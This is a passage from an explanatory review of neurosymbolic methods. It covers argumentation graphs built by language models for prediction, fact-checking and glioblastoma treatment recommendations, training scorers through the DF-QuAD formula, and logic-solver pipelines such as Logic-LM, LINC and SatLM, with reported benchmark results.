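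The graph contributes less to the last step than it seems to, because the decision model scores 76.99% without any arguments. The graph adds 1.42 points, or about 31 questions. About 22 of those come from the Supreme Court cases, where Qnt-Arg scores 81.00% but a majority vote over five ordinary answers scores 83.60%. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash supplies the starting prediction itself, the overall score is 75.30%, which is about a point better than asking the same model directly and slightly worse than using chain of thought with it.

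The graph helps most when the direct prediction is uncertain. When the decision model's confidence was 0.8 or higher, the graph corrected 25 errors but introduced 33 new ones, so the less confident predictions must have produced a net gain of about 39. In one of these, the decision model gave a probability of 0.385 to the claim that the side in favour of allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport had won over more of the audience. Two second-layer arguments, that the opposing side's emotional anecdotes might not persuade undecided voters, weakened two attackers enough to raise the claim's score to 0.526. Without them, it would have reached only 0.492. The supporters of the motion had in fact gained 19 points. It might make sense to build a graph only for uncertain cases, which would also avoid most of the computation.

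Han and colleagues tested whether a model could read the finished graph and give its own verdict, without a formula. Given the arguments, links, scores and starting prediction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 75.07% of the time, compared with 78.41% for the DF-QuAD formula on the same graphs. Given only the text of the arguments, the model was right 73.92% of the time.

This is the study's clearest evidence that the symbolic layer itself contributes. It may help partly because DF-QuAD reverses a confident starting prediction only when the opposing side has a large lead. The model was given the same prediction but was less accurate than the prediction alone, so it must have overruled it too often or for poor reasons. A model using its long reasoning mode might do better, but Han and colleagues did not test that.

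### Grounded acceptance

Han and colleagues designed a different method for retrieved evidence, Qlt-Arg, which determines which passages to accept without computing their final strengths. It uses grounded semantics, from Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argumentation. It first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments it has already accepted, and repeats this step until it finds no more.

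Suppose the claim is that a factory was operating in 2010, and a search returns three items:

- A, with a credibility score of 0.9: the factory closed for good in 2008.
- B, with a score of 0.6: the factory was making cars in 2010.
- C, with a score of 0.4: the factory stood empty throughout 2010.

Suppose A contradicts B and B contradicts C, and A has the highest credibility score and C the lowest. Qlt-Arg turns each contradiction into an attack by the more credible item on the less credible one, so A attacks B and B attacks C. The procedure accepts A, because nothing attacks it, but does not accept B. It also accepts C, despite C's score, because A attacks C's only attacker, B.

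If the three items agreed, there would be no attacks, so the procedure would accept all of them at the first step and the model would receive the same list it already had. With ten passages, this happened for 73% of the claims in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 94% in DeepFact-Bench. Contradictory items with equal credibility also produce no attack, so the procedure can accept both sides of a disagreement.

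Qlt-Arg gives the model all the passages, their credibility scores and the list of accepted passages. The model then produces the verdict, which is not computed directly from the list. One test question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline reported a burn, but the article below it attributed the tear to vomiting. Given only the passages, the model answered "yes". A decision model called Jev scored the article above the headline, the procedure rejected the headline, and the model then answered "no". A user can check why the procedure rejected the headline, but not how much that affected the answer. The accepted list therefore only guides the model and, unlike the graph in an ArgLLM, does not faithfully explain its verdict.

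The list is often uninformative, so Han and colleagues also tested a filtered version that uses Qlt-Arg only when the procedure rejects at least one passage. Otherwise, the model reads the passages in the ordinary way. The table gives the results with ten passages.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without passages | 78.56% | 68.00% | 84.00% |
| Model reading passages | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
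| Decision model reading passages | 76.27% | 80.00% | 86.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| Qnt-Arg, adapted to passages | 69.51% | 76.38% | 84.00% |
| Qlt-Arg on every claim | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| Qlt-Arg, filtered | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

The filtered version beats ordinary reading on all three sets, and also did so with five passages, but the margins are tiny. On AVeriTeC it is ahead by about five claims. On CONFACT, Qlt-Arg works better without the filter. Adding only the list of accepted passages there lowered accuracy from 78.23% to 76.72%, while adding only the credibility scores gave 78.52% and adding both gave 80.33%. Perhaps the model can use the list only when the scores indicate why the procedure rejected a passage.

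Neither method transfers well. Qnt-Arg scores about three points higher than Qlt-Arg on the debates but almost eleven points lower on CONFACT. Someone building a system for a new task would therefore need labelled examples to choose between them, even though neither requires training.

### Reusable graphs from clinical guidelines

ArgLLMs, ArgRAG and both of Han and colleagues' methods build a new graph for every question. ArgEval instead builds its graphs from written policy before it processes any case. Dejl and colleagues propose it for decisions that users can correct permanently, and tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

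They started with four clinical guidelines, which they split into 67 passages. A model extracted 179 treatments, and they kept nine: the single treatments, at the most specific level, that at least three of the four guidelines mentioned. These included surgery, two doses of radiotherapy and several drugs. For each treatment, the model then

- wrote arguments for and against recommending it, with no fixed number on either side;
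- gave each argument a base score;
- stated the condition under which each argument applies, and translated this condition into a form that a program can check.

For a new patient, the model only has to read the case description and fill in a list of facts, such as age and tumour location. A program then removes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet, and anything attached to it, and DF-QuAD scores what remains.

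One test patient is an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. His Karnofsky score is 90, so he can manage daily life almost normally. The graph for surgery has two supporting arguments, each scored 0.8, which apply only if surgeons can safely remove the tumour. They cannot do so in the thalamus, so the program drops both arguments. Two attacking arguments remain. One, scored 0.88, is that patients should have a biopsy instead when the tumour involves critical brain structures. The other, scored 0.7, is that trials have found no survival benefit from removal in elderly patients. Their combined strength is 1 − 0.12 × 0.3 = 0.964, which lowers the score for surgery from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.964, or about 0.02.

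Dejl and colleagues made 360 patient descriptions by combining four ages, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations, three results of a genetic test and two sexes. They then used a set of rules reviewed by an oncologist to label each treatment for each patient as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", which gave 3,240 labels. The main measure is the share of scores that match these labels. For the direct question in the table, a model scores one treatment for one patient, given the relevant guideline passages. The adapted ArgLLM builds a new graph for each patient-treatment pair.

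| Method | Match rate, gpt-oss-20b | Match rate, Qwen3-30B | Tokens read (millions) | Tokens written (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 87.8% | 86.3% | 17.0–17.8 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Adapted ArgLLM, 4 variants | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 78.1–96.1 | 19.9–25.8 |
| ArgEval, 8 variants | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% | 0.9–4.5 | 0.6–2.3 |

ArgEval's best variant has the highest match rate in the study, but the spread between variants matters more. The variants differ in whether the graph has one or two layers, whether the model rates the treatment itself, and whether the prompt includes a template of critical questions about medical treatments. With gpt-oss-20b, the template raised the match rate of the one-layer, neutral version from 69% to 80% but lowered the two-layer version's from 85% to 70%. With Qwen3-30B, it lowered the one-layer version's rate and raised the two-layer version's.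 Because the template's effect depends on both the model and the graph, a user would need labelled cases to find a good variant. Dejl and colleagues point out that a flaw in a general graph affects every patient, whereas a flaw in an ArgLLM's graph affects only one.

ArgEval performed much worse when the model rated the treatment to set its starting score. Averaged over both models, the variants with a neutral starting score reach 81% and those with a rated one reach 66%. Rating the claim had helped ArgLLMs, but there the model rated the same claim it had to judge. ArgEval's model rates a treatment in general, before it receives any information about the patient.

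The scoring rule may also favour neutral starts. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe", and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If the endpoints count, as the description suggests, a score of exactly 0.5 matches every label, and a treatment with a neutral start gets that score whenever none of its arguments apply. A system that always gave 0.5 would then have a perfect match rate. Dejl and colleagues therefore also report how well each method ranks the treatments. ArgEval's most accurate variant scores 0.977 out of 1 for ranking, compared with 0.953 for asking the same model directly and up to 0.982 for the adapted ArgLLM.

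The savings in computation are much clearer, and they matter because providers usually charge by the token. ArgEval's best variant read 2.65 million tokens and wrote 1.38 million, including those used to build the graphs. Asking the same model directly took about seven times as many input tokens and four times as many output tokens, and the adapted ArgLLM that used the fewest tokens took 29 and 16 times as many. Both alternatives return to the guidelines for every treatment and every patient, while ArgEval reads a short case description once per patient. Its advantage therefore grows with the number of patients and would disappear for a handful. Asking directly could also use fewer tokens than it did here, because a single prompt could cover all nine treatments.

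### Correcting one patient and changing the others

A correction in ArgEval changes a graph that is used for every later patient. Dejl and colleagues tested the effect using a deliberately mediocre variant, which matched 80.09% of the labels. For the 85-year-old man, it correctly ranked the lower dose of radiotherapy first, with a score of 0.99. But it gave surgery and the higher dose, both unsuitable for him, scores of 0.51, ranking them above temozolomide, which is a suitable drug.

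The graph for the higher dose had four applicable supporters, scored between 0.87 and 0.93, and two attackers, scored 0.85 and 0.80, on the grounds that elderly patients usually do better on the lower dose. Dejl and colleagues reduced all four supporters to 0.75 and raised the attackers to 0.97 and 0.90. Because both sides' totals were already close to 1, these six changes lowered the treatment's score only from 0.515 to just under 0.5, but that turned a mismatch into a match.

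The error about surgery had a different cause. The graph already contained the right objection, but when the model filled in the patient's facts, it did not infer that a tumour in the thalamus cannot be removed safely. Dejl and colleagues added this to the description of the relevant fact and named the thalamus as a critical structure. The score for surgery then fell from 0.51 to 0.02, and all nine treatments matched their labels for this patient, up from seven.

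Across all 360 patients, the match rate rose from 80.09% to 87.84%, or about 251 more matching labels, only two of which belong to the man whose case prompted the changes. Asking the same model directly gave a match rate of 87.75%, about three labels fewer than the corrected system. Ranking quality also improved, from 0.965 to 0.978.

A correction made for one patient greatly improved the results for others. A third of the patients have a tumour in the thalamus, and the clearer description could help with any of them. The new scores for radiotherapy matter mainly for elderly patients. If the two attackers apply only to elderly patients, as their content suggests, the higher dose would still score about 0.998 for a younger patient with the same four supporters.

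The total doesn't show whether any patients ended up with worse recommendations, because Dejl and colleagues report only the net change and don't separate the effects of the two corrections. The conditions were also favourable, since the people making the corrections had designed the system and could see the right answers. The patients came from a small grid of characteristics, in which each patient was paired with another who differed only in sex, and a simple set of rules produced the labels. Real patients vary more, and a clinician may be wrong about what needs correcting.

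A mistaken correction would spread just as widely. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, Akhtar and Freeman (2026) discuss this risk for software that labels sensors in buildings. In their invented example, the sensor name "DISCH-T" refers to mixed air on one manufacturer's air handlers and to supply air on another type of unit in the same product series. A reviewer who corrects the label for one unit could easily cause errors on others. Akhtar and Freeman propose that a correction should become a precedent only after someone has verified it, and that withdrawing it should flag every decision that relied on it. They have not built this check or measured its effects.

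With ArgEval, part of such a check would not require calling the model. If a user changes only base scores, a program can recompute every stored case and, before anyone approves the correction, could list the patients whose recommendations would change. Checking a new description of a fact would take more computation because the model would have to read each case again.

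## Training a model through the argument formula

ArgLLMs lose accuracy when every claim starts at a neutral score of 0.5. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Toni and five colleagues at Imperial College London try to recover that accuracy by training. Their system, inference-time argumentation (ITA), can train the part that writes the arguments, the part that scores them, or both. They compare it with a training-free pipeline and end-to-end training, mainly on Qwen3-8B.

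Training the scorer raised the argument system's performance to roughly that of end-to-end training. But training it using only the verdicts as feedback made its scores a less reliable measure of which arguments were good.

### Three verdicts from one number

In ITA, a writer produces any number of arguments for and against a claim, all in one layer, and a scorer gives each a base score. The claim always starts at 0.5, which reduces DF-QuAD to a single line:

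strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*S* − *A*),

where *S* and *A* are the combined strengths of the supporters and the attackers. The system outputs "false" if the strength is at most 1/3, "true" if it is at least 2/3, and "uncertain" in between. A claim therefore counts as true only if its supporters lead by at least a third.

"Uncertain" is a separate verdict, meant for claims on which the available information conflicts. One such claim in the tests is that using robots in manufacturing leads to better products. Suppose the writer produces two supporters, which the scorer rates 0.8 and 0.6, and one attacker, which it rates 0.7. Then *S* is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, the strength is 0.61, and the system correctly outputs "uncertain".

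The writer is prompted to give only arguments it finds convincing and may leave a side empty. This gives it a lot of influence over the verdict. A single supporter rated 0.5, with no attackers, raises the claim's score to 0.75, which counts as "true". If both sides have at least one argument and every argument scores 0.5, the claim comes out true only with exactly one attacker and three or more supporters.

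### How the scorer learns from verdicts

The scorer is Qwen3-8B with a small network on top that outputs a number between 0 and 1. It reads the claim, the argument, and whether the argument supports or attacks the claim. There are no correct scores for it to copy, so training has two stages:

1. The small network learns to reproduce the percentages that Qwen3-8B gives when someone simply asks it to rate an argument. The language model itself stays fixed.
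2. The scorer rates all the arguments for a claim, DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the training program compares this with a target of 1 for true, 0.5 for uncertain or 0 for false. The squared difference is the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. This stage also adjusts the language model, through a small set of added weights.

The second stage works because DF-QuAD is differentiable. If a supporter's score rises slightly, the claim's strength rises by 0.5 times that amount, multiplied by (1 − score) for each of the other supporters. Attackers follow the same rule with the sign reversed. In the robot example, the rates are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the supporter at 0.8, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the supporter at 0.6, and −0.5 for the attacker. The claim's strength of 0.61 is above its target of 0.5, so training pushes both supporters' scores down and the attacker's score up,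 with the largest push on the attacker. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) uses the same rates to explain results, since they measure how sensitive a claim's strength is to each argument's score.

The rates shrink as the number of arguments grows. With four supporters at 0.7, each has a rate of 0.5 × 0.3³, or about 0.014. Adding arguments therefore weakens the training signal, just as it weakens a user's objection in a large graph.

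Gould and Toni had already trained base scores through a differentiable argumentation formula in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), but the arguments were supplied in advance. In ITA, a language model writes the arguments, so the scorer must be able to score whatever text the model produces.

Two optional losses concern the arguments themselves. The consistency loss penalises the scorer for rating three paraphrases of one argument differently. The ranking loss uses lists of four arguments in descending order of quality and penalises the scorer unless each better argument outscores each worse one by at least 0.1. If the better of two arguments scores 0.62 and the worse 0.58, the gap is 0.04, which is 0.06 short of the required margin, so the penalty is 0.06.

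### How the writer earns its reward

The writer chooses words, and a training program cannot pass a gradient back through that choice, so ITA trains it with GRPO while the scorer stays fixed. The reward depends on the claim's final strength, *v*, and on the correct label:

- For a true claim, the reward is 100 if *v* is at least 2/3, and otherwise 300*v* − 100.
- For a false claim, the rule is the mirror image, with full reward up to 1/3.
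- For an uncertain claim, the reward is 100 between 1/3 and 2/3 and falls steadily to −100 at 0 and at 1.

If the robot claim had been true, its strength of 0.61 would have given a reward of 83, even though the verdict would have been wrong. The average reward over all possible strengths is the same for each label, so the writer gains nothing by generally favouring one verdict.

### Training-free, end-to-end and through the formula

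The training set contains 1,000 claims, divided almost equally among the three labels. One test set, TFU (for true, false and uncertain), has 750 claims, also divided almost equally. The other has 1,746 claims from AVeriTeC, about two-thirds of them false. For AVeriTeC the researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the three labels, so a system that always gave the same answer would score about 33% on either test set. No system could look up evidence.

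In the table, the "Qwen-taught" scorer learned from arguments written by Qwen3-8B, and the "GPT-taught" scorer learned from arguments written by OpenAI's larger GPT-5. At test time, untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the arguments except where the table lists a trained writer. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| System | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no training | 63.5% (59.9–66.8) | 45.4% (42.7–48.3) |
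| Direct, supervised fine-tuning | 65.9% (62.4–69.2) | 44.6% (42.1–47.2) |
| Direct, GRPO | 59.2% (55.6–62.5) | 48.5% (46.1–51.1) |
| Arguments, every score 0.5 | 55.5% (51.9–59.1) | 40.5% (38.2–42.7) |
| Arguments, prompted scores | 58.5% (54.9–62.0) | 40.6% (38.1–43.0) |
| Trained writer, prompted scores | 59.1% (55.5–62.5) | 42.6% (40.1–45.1) |
| Qwen-taught scorer, verdicts only | 58.8% (55.2–62.3) | 41.5% (38.8–44.2) |
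| Qwen-taught scorer, all losses | 59.0% (55.3–62.6) | 47.1% (44.2–50.1) |
| GPT-taught scorer, verdicts only | 67.7% (64.3–71.2) | 46.0% (43.1–48.8) |
| GPT-taught scorer, all losses | 58.4% (54.8–61.9) | 46.6% (43.8–49.5) |
| Trained writer, Qwen-taught scorer, all losses | 58.1% (54.5–61.6) | 46.8% (43.9–49.8) |
| Trained writer, GPT-taught scorer, verdicts only | 66.8% (63.5–70.1) | 45.8% (42.9–48.7) |

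Without training, the model scores about five points lower on each set when it answers through arguments than when it is asked directly. The model's ratings of its own arguments add little, since rating every argument 0.5 works almost as well. Most of the training-free pipeline's correct answers must therefore come from how many arguments the model writes on each side.

The GPT-taught scorer trained on verdicts alone makes up the loss, beating the training-free pipeline by 9.2 and 5.4 points on the two test sets. The confidence intervals don't overlap on either set. This scorer also did best on 150 separate validation claims, so choosing it for the comparison didn't require the test results.

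The evidence that it beats end-to-end training is much weaker. On TFU it is 1.8 points ahead of supervised fine-tuning, or about 14 claims, and on AVeriTeC it is 2.5 points behind direct GRPO. The intervals overlap widely in both cases and don't account for variation between training runs. The end-to-end results were also inconsistent, with each of the two methods improving on the untrained model on one dataset and doing worse on the other. Direct GRPO was limited to 512 tokens per answer, which would cut off a long chain of thought, so direct training may be able to score higher.

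Some of the scorers' gains may come from GPT-5. When Qwen3-8B learned only from its own arguments and the verdicts, it gained 0.3 and 0.9 points over prompted scores. The Qwen-taught scorer improved clearly on AVeriTeC only after adding the two extra losses, for which GPT-5 wrote the paraphrases and ranked arguments. The direct models learned from the labels alone, without GPT-5's help. But help from a stronger model isn't always necessary. With quadratic energy in place of DF-QuAD, the Qwen-taught scorer trained on verdicts alone reached 46.4% on AVeriTeC.

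TFU also has a weakness that AVeriTeC lacks. Its true and false claims come from StrategyClaim, while its uncertain ones come from DEBATunE, a collection of debate topics. The training set is split in a similar way. Its uncertain claims come from a dataset of claims with no settled truth value, introduced in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025), and the others come from TruthfulClaim. A trained system could therefore do well partly by recognising what uncertain claims tend to sound like, which may help explain why the best scorer gained more on TFU.

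A second model, Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, showed a weaker version of the same result. Its best learned scorers reached 51.7% on TFU and 40.4% on AVeriTeC, up from 49.2% and 37.0% for the best training-free versions. The untrained model scored 52.4% and 44.4% when asked directly, so the argument system was still four points behind on AVeriTeC. For Gemma, the best scorer on both datasets had learned from the model's own arguments, without GPT-5.

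The cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3 were a guess, so the researchers tested how much they affected the results. Tuning them on the training claims left the best scorer almost unchanged, at 67.8% and 46.1%. Results for the other scorers trained without a new writer changed by up to three points in either direction. Narrowing the uncertain band to between 0.4 and 0.6 during the writer's training lowered one combined system's score from 58.1% to 53.8% on TFU but raised it from 46.8% to 48.5% on AVeriTeC. These results do not suggest that better cut-offs would change the overall comparison.

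### Why training the writer added so little

With prompted scores, training the writer added 0.6 points on TFU and 2 on AVeriTeC, both well within the margin of error. Training the writer took 11 to 19 hours on three large graphics processors, while the scorer's main training stage took 10 to 20 minutes on the same hardware.

One likely reason is that the writer produced only two sets of arguments per claim in each training step. When two samples have different rewards, GRPO always gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of how far each fell short. For example, if two attempts at a true claim reach strengths of 0.61 and 0.60 and earn rewards of 83 and 80, they get the same advantages as if they had earned 100 and −100.

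Researchers disagree about how much small groups hurt training. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model was less stable with two samples than with four or eight, and notes that DeepSeekMath used 64. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also found that larger groups learned faster on school arithmetic problems. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a result in which two samples matched sixteen, because the model learns mostly from the contrast between a good and a bad answer. It adds that this works best when the model succeeds 30% to 70% of the time, since on harder problems both samples often fail and the model learns nothing from them. ITA's graded reward avoids this problem because two wrong attempts usually earn different amounts, but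 a trivial difference between them then affects training as much as a large one.

Combining a trained writer with a trained scorer gave slightly lower accuracy than the trained scorer alone, in both pairings and on both sets. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* suggests this happens because a scorer learns to rate one kind of argument, and training the writer changes the kind it receives. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the GPT-taught scorer had learned from GPT-5's arguments and still did well on those of untrained Qwen3-8B.

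The order of training may matter more. The scorer had already learned from the training set that the writer then practised on. If it gave the right verdict on most claims whatever the writer did, both of the writer's attempts would often earn full marks, and the writer would have little to learn from. The researchers suggest training the two parts together or in alternation, which might avoid both problems.

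### What happens to the scores

Readers of an argument graph will assume that an argument scored 0.9 is better than one scored 0.3. The researchers tested whether this holds on 149 new lists of four arguments. GPT-5 wrote each list in descending order of quality, and the researchers kept only lists whose order Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered twice from a shuffled version. Agreement between the scorer's order and the original is 1 if they match, 0.8 if two neighbouring arguments are swapped, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The researchers also measured how much scores varied between paraphrases of the same argument.

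| Source of scores | Variance between paraphrases | Agreement with ranking | Accuracy on TFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.878 | 58.5% |
| Qwen-taught, verdicts only | 0.007 | 0.525 | 58.8% |
| Qwen-taught, all losses | 0.005 | 0.944 | 59.0% |
| GPT-taught, verdicts only | 0.008 | 0.709 | 67.7% |
| GPT-taught, all losses | 0.006 | 0.921 | 58.4% |

With prompted scores, the agreement was 0.878. Training on verdicts alone lowered it to 0.709 for the scorer with the most accurate verdicts on TFU, and to 0.525 for the other. The researchers suggest that noise in the artificial rankings may be partly responsible, but the prompted scores were tested on the same lists, so that noise cannot explain much of the fall.

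A better explanation is that the DF-QuAD formula treats the arguments on one side as interchangeable. If a strong supporting argument scores 0.9 and a weak one 0.3, *S* is 0.93. It is still 0.93 if the scores are swapped, so a loss that depends only on the verdict does not penalize the mistake.

A scorer could even do well while largely ignoring the arguments. It is given the claim and each argument's side, so it could judge whether the claim is true, then score the arguments for that verdict high and the others low. The claim's starting score would stay at 0.5, but the argument scores would now contain the unexplained judgement that ArgLLMs put in the starting score. The diagnostics fit a mild version of this. Training on verdicts made the scores less sensitive to an argument's quality and steadier under rewording, and both would follow if the scorer relied less on the text. It clearly doesn't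 ignore the text altogether, since agreement stayed well above zero.

The same problem occurs in models that first predict human-readable concepts, such as the grade of a tumour, and then compute a decision from them. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) calls it leakage, meaning that the concept scores absorb information about the answer that doesn't belong in them. In a simple test, a model had to learn two yes-or-no concepts and a label that was positive if either concept was present. When training put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, the score for one concept followed the label more closely than it followed the concept itself. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the term "reasoning shortcuts" for a similar problem in image tasks, where systems reach correct answers through wrongly recognised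 symbols.

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several causes, three of which could apply to ITA. Training may supervise the concepts too little, and verdict-only training doesn't directly supervise the argument scores after the first stage. The set of concepts may be incomplete, just as a writer may miss the decisive argument. The final step may be too rigid to compute the right answer from accurate scores, and ITA's final step is a fixed formula. More supervision of the concepts reduced leakage in their experiments but didn't eliminate it.

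A user's correction may lose its meaning even though the graph still responds to it correctly. Lowering an attacker's score still never lowers the claim's strength, because DF-QuAD guarantees this wherever the scores came from. But if an argument's score of 0.9 mostly reflects the model's opinion of the claim, a user who finds a flaw in the argument is adjusting a number that didn't measure the argument's quality.

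### Whether accuracy has to cost meaning

The extra losses restored the ranking, to 0.944 and 0.921, but the GPT-taught scorer's accuracy on TFU fell from 67.7% to 58.4%. The appendices of *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* report more mixed results than this one, which on its own suggests a direct trade-off between correct verdicts and meaningful reasons. The next table shows how many points accuracy changed when the researchers added the ranking and consistency losses to verdict training.

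| Scorer | Formula | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-taught | DF-QuAD | −9.3 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen-taught | DF-QuAD | +0.2 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-taught | Quadratic energy | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen-taught | Quadratic energy | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| Gemma, GPT-taught | DF-QuAD | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Gemma, Gemma-taught | DF-QuAD | −2.5 | −1.3 |

Accuracy rose in seven of the twelve comparisons and fell in five, and the 9.3-point drop was by far the largest change. The same GPT-taught scorer kept its accuracy, at 68.0%, with quadratic energy. The choice of formula hardly mattered for ArgLLMs with two arguments, but it may matter here because the graphs are wider.

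A scorer that rates good arguments highly on both sides will push both of DF-QuAD's totals towards 1. Suppose a true claim has supporters at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and one attacker at 0.8. DF-QuAD gives it 0.60, which is "uncertain". Quadratic energy, which adds the scores, gives it 0.86, which is "true". This can only be part of the explanation. If the strengths had just bunched in the middle, tuning the cut-offs should have recovered some accuracy, but the scorer stayed at 57.6%. The researchers also report ranking agreement only for the DF-QuAD scorers, so it is unknown whether the accurate quadratic-energy version has meaningful scores too.

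Evidence from ordinary chains of thought suggests that a model can be trained to rely on its written reasoning without losing accuracy. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the final answer. They then cut each chain short at different points to see whether the model would still give the same answer. Accuracy improved overall, but on 19 of the tasks the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning ended up having little effect on the answer and giving another model little help in working it out, models trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer, or for reasoning that let another model work it out, improved both properties and kept accuracy about the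 same.

ITA rules out the failure that Yu and colleagues measured, because its formula computes the verdict only from the arguments and their scores. However, training on verdicts alone doesn't ensure that the scores describe the arguments. Rewarding the arguments' influence on the verdict would therefore not help ITA, which needs supervision of what the scores mean.

High agreement with a ranking is limited evidence of that meaning. GPT-5 wrote the lists used to train and test the scorers, so a scorer might have learned patterns in how GPT-5 writes deliberately weak arguments. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concept scores can carry hidden information about the answer, and describes a check that uses only concepts known to be irrelevant to the task. An equivalent check for ITA would replace a claim's arguments with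 irrelevant ones and test whether the verdicts were still right more often than chance. If they were, the scores would depend on the claim rather than the arguments.

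## Translating problems into logic and calling a solver

DF-QuAD's formula gives a claim a degree of support. When an answer either follows from the stated facts and rules or doesn't, a logic solver can replace the formula. The language model then only has to translate the problem into a notation that the solver accepts. In 2023 this design beat chain of thought on most tests of logic, often by ten points or more. By 2025 the strongest models did about as well on some of the same tests without a solver, although a solver still helped with longer problems. Nearly all failures in these pipelines come from the translation.

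### One puzzle in first-order logic

Every pharmacist in a town speaks Italian. Nobody who speaks Italian missed the concert. Rosa is a pharmacist in the town. Did she miss the concert?

First-order logic expresses such statements with predicates, which stand for properties or relations. Pharmacist(x) means that x is a pharmacist. The symbol ∀x means "for every x", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The puzzle becomes:

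1. ∀x (Pharmacist(x) → SpeaksItalian(x))
2. ∀x (SpeaksItalian(x) → ¬MissedConcert(x))
3. Pharmacist(rosa)

The statement to test is MissedConcert(rosa). Lines 1 and 3 imply SpeaksItalian(rosa), and line 2 then implies ¬MissedConcert(rosa), so the statement is false. Prover9, a theorem prover that several of these systems use, proves a statement by adding its negation to the premises and searching for a contradiction.

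A solver can test whether the premises imply a statement and whether they imply its negation. If they imply neither, the answer is "undetermined". Some solvers, including Prolog in its usual mode, instead return "false" for any statement they cannot prove.

Now suppose the model writes the second line as ∀x (ItalianSpeaker(x) → ¬MissedConcert(x)). A human reader would hardly notice the change, but the solver treats SpeaksItalian and ItalianSpeaker as unrelated symbols. Nothing in the formulas makes Rosa an ItalianSpeaker, so the second rule never applies to her and the solver returns "undetermined". The solver is sound, meaning that it derives only what follows from its premises, and "undetermined" is correct for these formulas even though it is the wrong answer to the puzzle. The output doesn't reveal the error, since some puzzles really are undetermined.

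### Three systems from 2023

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, divide the work into three stages:

1. The model reads a description of the notation with a few worked examples, then writes out the facts, the rules and the question. There are four notations for four types of problem, and the researchers chose one for each test in advance.
2. A solver for that notation computes the result.
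3. A short program or the model itself matches the result to one of the answer options.

If the formulas break the rules of the notation, the solver returns an error message. Logic-LM can then show the model its formulas, the message and some examples of common mistakes with their corrections, and ask for a new version. It repeats this until the formulas run or it reaches a limit. If they never run, it uses chain of thought instead.

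*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses voting instead. The model translates each problem ten times, with enough randomness that the translations differ. Prover9 runs them all, and the system picks the most common answer among the translations that run. Suppose six translations of the concert puzzle use one name for speaking Italian, three use two names, and one doesn't run because it lacks a bracket. The system then answers "false", which has six votes to three for "undetermined". Voting can correct scattered mistakes, but not a mistake that most of the translations share.

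*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is mainly concerned with planning the steps of a solution. In Program-Aided Language Models, the model had to do this before it could write the steps as code, whereas in SatLM it only states the constraints. Given x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, the model writes down both equations, and the solver Z3 finds that x is 2 and y is 1. Z3 also distinguishes between constraints that contain an error, take too long to solve, contradict each other (as x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 do), or allow several solutions (as x = y + 1 and x > 0 do). In all these cases the system can decline to answer instead of guessing.

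The table shows some of the published results. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA consist of machine-written facts and rules, such as "Bob is big" or "Each jompus is a wumpus". In LogicalDeduction, the task is to work out the order of objects in a row. Experts wrote FOLIO's problems in more natural English, and AR-LSAT comes from law school admission tests.

| System and model | Test | Chain of thought | With solver |
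|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | PrOntoQA | 98.8% | 83.2% |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | LogicalDeduction | 75.3% | 87.6% |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | FOLIO | 70.6% | 78.9% |
| Logic-LM, GPT-4 | AR-LSAT | 35.1% | 43.0% |
| LINC, StarCoder+ | FOLIO | 41.8% | 56.0% |
| LINC, GPT-4 | FOLIO | 75.3% | 72.5% |
| LINC, GPT-4 | ProofWriter | about 72% | 98.3% |
| SatLM, Codex | ProofWriter | 80.1% | 99.7% |
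| SatLM, Codex | AR-LSAT | 23.5% | 35.0% |

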